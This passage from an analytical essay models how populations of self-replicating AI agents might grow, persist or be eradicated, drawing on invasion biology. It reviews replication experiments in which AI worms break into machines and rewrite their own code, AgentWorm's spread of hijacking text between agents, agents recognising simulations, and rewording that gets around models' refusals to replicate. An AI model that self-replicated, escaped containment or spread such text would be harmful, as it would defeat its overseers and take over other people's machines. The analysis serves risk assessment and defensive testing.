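Now take a population that doubles every three days when nobody is removing copies. The three days are illustrative, chosen to fit the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect for small models on household devices. Each day the population grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. To keep it level, defenders must remove a share x of the copies each day such that:

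1.26 × (1 − x) = 1

This gives x = 0.206, so they must clear about 21% of all copies every day to hold the population steady, and more than that to shrink it. The break-even share is 50% a day if the population doubles daily, and 9% a day if it doubles weekly.

Near the break-even point, small differences in the daily removal rate matter a great deal. If defenders remove 20% of copies a day, 10,000 copies will grow to 20,000 in about three months. At 25% a day, the population will fall to a single copy in a little over five months, and at 30% in about ten weeks. A single raid that removes 90% of the copies sets the population back by only ten days if defenders then stop.

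For comparison, Conficker infections in the median country fell by 37% a year, or about 0.13% a day. That figure understates how many machines people cleaned, because the worm was still infecting new ones. It also comes from a worm that had become harmless to most of its hosts. But it gives little reason to expect ordinary maintenance to remove a fifth of all copies every day.

Defenders may also find it harder to maintain their removal rate as copies become scarce, as the hunters on Raoul Island did with goats. Suppose they can remove 30% of a large population each day but only 15% of a small one. The population will shrink until the daily removal rate drops to 21%, where removals only offset new copies, and then level off. Testers should therefore measure the removal rate at several population sizes, including the last few copies.

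### Populations in which copies help one another

Both calculations treat copies as independent. Crawley and Tanaka ask what happens if agents cooperate on getting into new machines, so that a larger group succeeds more often. In their model, a population of N agents makes one joint attempt in each round. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same round, a fraction μ of the agents is lost. The population grows if:

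κ × p(N) > μ

If the agents worked alone, p would not depend on N, and the population would grow or shrink at every size. To model cooperation, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, in which a bigger group can explore more of them. This gives:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of the largest group that somebody has tested, which has N₀ members, and β describes how much extra members help. Setting κ × p(N) equal to μ gives the critical size:

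N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the illustrative case, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to break even. Cooperation creates an Allee effect, so the population grows only above a critical size, which is about 463 agents when β is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might call the model safe, although 500 copies would grow in number.

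The critical size is very sensitive to β. It would be about 86 if β were 0.07 and about 13,400 if β were 0.0175. Small groups also make β hard to measure. If β is 0.035, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%, and testers would need roughly 3,300 runs at each size to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 16 and 463 agents, the rates would be 10% and 20%, so about 200 runs at each size would be enough.

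That supports Crawley and Tanaka's proposal for ecological red teaming, which means testing larger and larger groups of agents in controlled conditions and measuring how success, additions and losses change. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents.

They describe the model as a toy theory, and two of its assumptions favour growth. It keeps the share of agents lost constant, although a larger group should attract more attention, and it lets every member add copies after one joint success. The worm built by Guan and colleagues offers a partial check because its copies cooperated, sharing stolen login details and reserving targets so that no two attacked the same machine at once. If cooperation had been the main influence on growth, growth per copy should have risen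 with the number of copies. Instead, the total grew roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed, so growth per copy fell. But the network had only 33 machines, and the worm presumably took over the easy ones first, which could have hidden a benefit from cooperation.

A model split across several devices, like the one on Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, has a simpler threshold because it stops working if too few pieces remain. Testers could measure how many spare boxes it needs by switching boxes off at random and recording how long the model keeps answering, which requires no self-copying.

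Repeated releases can sustain a population even when each agent leaves fewer than one successor on average. Suppose ten agents escape every month, each lasts a month, and each leaves 0.8 successors. The population will settle at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 agents. It would die out if the escapes stopped, so a count of 50 agents would not be evidence of establishment.

*AgentWorm* (2026) applies an epidemic model to malicious text that spreads between agents belonging to different people. It measures how often the text takes over an agent built on each of several language models, then projects the spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that each contacts five others per cycle. The success rates of 40% to 84% give 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle. If 5% of infected agents are cleaned each cycle, about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant model. The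 paper concludes that more frequent cleaning cannot prevent a large outbreak and that developers have to isolate agents so that the text cannot persist.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. The paper labels its 2.0 to 4.2 as reproduction numbers, but they count infections per cycle, not per lifetime. An agent that stays infected for 20 cycles and causes 2.0 new infections in each has a reproduction number of 40. If each agent contacted one other every ten cycles, a 40% success rate would give 0.04 new infections per infected agent per cycle. That is below the 5% removal rate, so the text would die out. Researchers could measure the number of contacts from ordinary logs without spreading anything.

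### Checking a forecast without releasing anything

Nobody has a collection of AI agents whose fate in the wild is known, so researchers would have to check a replication screen against substitutes.

Evaluators could test whether agents' scores on short tasks predict whether their copies persist on test networks. One team would score perhaps 20 agents, including some older or deliberately weakened ones, and publish a forecast for each, such as a 30% chance that copies are still running after a month. A second team would build the networks and run the agents without seeing the scores, a separation like the one Lonsdale recommended for weeds. If the short tasks predicted these results poorly, they would be unlikely to work as a screen on the open internet. Even with good predictions, the screen's positive predictive value there would remain unknown, because it also depends on the base rate.

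#### Closed networks with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show how much defenders can change a result. Their attacker was an AI agent trying to break into as many machines as possible. On two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, it captured all the hidden markers when there were no defenders and none when AI defenders used their best strategy. On a military network, defenders reduced the number of machines it took from all 16 to none. On the company network, a defender running on Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker threefold and cut the number of machines it took by 45%.

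In the paper's headline results, attackers succeed 41 to 100% of the time without defenders and 0 to 55% with them. These ranges are less informative than the comparisons on the same network, because some networks were tested only without defenders. Several of the researchers also work for a security company or for the supplier of the military and company networks, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

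The attacker in this study did not copy itself, but a replication test could use the same design by running the agent with and without defenders and measuring how its birth and death rates change. The result would apply only to the defenders tested, and a real company may have better software but no one monitoring it at the weekend. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about training defensive agents in simulated networks, where results depend on the particular scenarios and on assumptions about what the detectors can observe.

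#### Long runs

Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times for seven days each, far longer than the other replication experiments. On average, it reached 20.4 of the 33 machines (62%), and it produced up to seven generations of copies. It took about five days to reach half the network. All the copies drew on a shared pool of graphics chips, which may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from one infected machine. In a separate test with chips attached to the target machines, 69% of 32 attempts produced a copy that ran its own model.

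An experiment of this size could measure the loss rate well. If the number of copies rose steadily, each run averaged about ten copies over seven days, or 70 copy-days, and the 15 runs together provided about 1,000. If no copy stopped in 1,000 copy-days, testers could be 95% confident that the daily loss rate was below 0.3%, provided that copies fail independently. But this network had no defenders, and no owners restarted or replaced machines, so a low loss rate there would be weak evidence of a low rate in real networks. Adding defenders, restarts and replacements would take far fewer resources than building another network.

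Even a test that runs for several months cannot reproduce events that happen once every few years, such as a change of operating system. Boot viruses lasted until people stopped starting their computers from floppy disks, and no test on the computers of 1990 would have revealed that this change would end them.

Long runs also need stronger containment, because a leak would release the agent into the wild. The worm several times rewrote its own code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. Guan and colleagues therefore placed every barrier outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not reach it. They blocked outgoing traffic by default and supplied software downloads from a stored collection that looked like the internet. Another check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm elsewhere. They counted a copy only if a separate program found it running, rather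 than trusting the worm's own logs.

Agents may behave differently if they recognise a simulation, as some did in RepliBench. AISI lists complete replication tests in realistic security environments as future work and says they are difficult to build because real systems are complex.

#### Decoy systems

Decoy computers, which security researchers call honeypots, look like easy targets but exist only to record intruders. They could provide evidence about agents that other people have released. Suppose each agent tries 100 machines a day, chosen at random from ten million, of which 1,000 are decoys. Each agent will reach a decoy about once every 100 days. Researchers would notice a population of 1,000 agents within hours, but a single agent could easily run for months without reaching a decoy.

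A lack of visits would therefore be stronger evidence against a large population than against a small one. It would count as evidence only if agents chose targets the way the researchers assumed. An agent looking for powerful graphics chips, for example, would ignore a decoy without them. Decoys record only attempts to arrive, so they cannot measure how long copies last elsewhere. Researchers also have to stop a captured agent from attacking anyone else, and this may reveal to the agent that it is on a decoy.

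#### Worm records

Old worms and viruses provide known real-world outcomes, which the other methods lack. Researchers could collect what people knew when each program appeared, such as how many machines it could infect, how visible it was and whether a patch existed. They could then fit a forecasting method to the earlier programs and test it on the later ones. IBM's virus records would be especially useful because they include thousands of viruses that never appeared in an incident, whereas most accounts of worms cover only the famous successes.

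This would test whether the method can forecast persistence well from facts about a program and its environment. It would not show what the agents themselves contribute, because Conficker did not need money or a model provider and could not try a new approach when its usual one failed.

### Where agents differ from plants and animals

An agent can establish more easily than a wind-blown seed because it can examine a machine before trying to enter. If one site in a hundred is suitable, about 99 of every 100 seeds land in the wrong place, but an agent facing the same odds may lose only the time it takes to look. Planning therefore helps when few machines are suitable, but not when none are.

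Agents can also use new information faster than a species can evolve. Guan and colleagues included three machines whose weaknesses became public only after the worm's model had finished training. The worm was given the public descriptions and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. When one copy found login details, all the others could use them at once. Animals have to pass a useful behaviour or gene from one individual to another, which takes time even in social species.

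A population of identical copies may cooperate unusually well. The National Academies describe Argentine ants that lost much of their genetic variety when they reached California. The ants became worse at telling nestmates from strangers, so their colonies fought less and lived at much higher densities. Copies of one agent might share machines and information for a similar reason, although nobody has tested whether they would keep sharing if their instructions or notes diverged.

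When an agent fails, someone can correct the fault and release it again the next day. Something similar happened when others modified the published code of the Mirai worm. A series of failed releases is therefore weaker evidence of safety with agents than with birds, because the next release may have a higher birth rate than the last. People can also pay an agent's bills and restart it. Settlers gave some introduced animals similar support, but a criminal could support thousands of copies at little extra cost.

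Other differences favour the defenders. A software company can publish one patch for every affected machine, and a model provider can cut off all the copies it recognises in an afternoon. The nearest equivalent in nature is a flood or fire that strikes a species' whole range at once. Some of the theory reviewed by the National Academies suggests that, under such catastrophes, a population's average survival time grows only with the logarithm of its size. A million copies would then last only twice as long as a thousand. If copies were lost independently, the larger population would have a far greater advantage.

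But a patch works only where somebody installs it. As Guan and colleagues note, a patch for the weakness WannaCry used had been available for months before the worm struck. Withdrawing a hosted model is closer to a true catastrophe because it requires no action from the owners of infected machines. Scaffold-only agents are therefore probably more exposed to sudden collapse than any established plant or insect, while weight-carrying agents on neglected devices are not.

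Unlike a weed, an agent may also refuse to reproduce. In Palisade's experiment, the largest Qwen model refused in none of 114 runs at the second target but in 327 of 421 at the third. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate at the third target from 6% to 1.4% and raises the number of targets a copy would have to try from 16 to about 70. Different wording could get around the refusals, so they mainly hinder agents that nobody has prepared to spread.

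### Which biological findings carry over

The arithmetic of founders and thresholds carries over best to AI agents because it depends on births and deaths, not on what is reproducing. For the same reason, defenders must still remove individuals faster than they appear, at every population size.

Environmental match should also remain important. An agent that can adapt to unfamiliar hardware can run in more places than an ordinary worm, but it still needs memory, a connection and either money or a machine whose owner won't notice it. AI tests already support the finding that success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. Claude Opus 4 broke into every one of Palisade's targets but rarely produced a working copy.

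The evidence from eradication campaigns probably applies in part to self-replicating AI agents. Detectability and the size of the infested area predicted successful eradication better than breeding speed did, and both have clear counterparts in computer networks. But area matters less when a provider can act everywhere at once. Breeding speed also matters more if the number of copies doubles within hours, before anyone can organise a response.

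The specific traits and base rates found in invasion biology do not carry over to AI agents. Even among fishes, the traits that predict invasion differ between the Great Lakes and California, so there is no reason to expect traits such as large brains or small eggs to have useful equivalents in software. Depending on the group, perhaps one in a hundred to one in two introduced species become established, and there is no basis for saying where AI agents would fall in that range, or whether they would fall within it at all.
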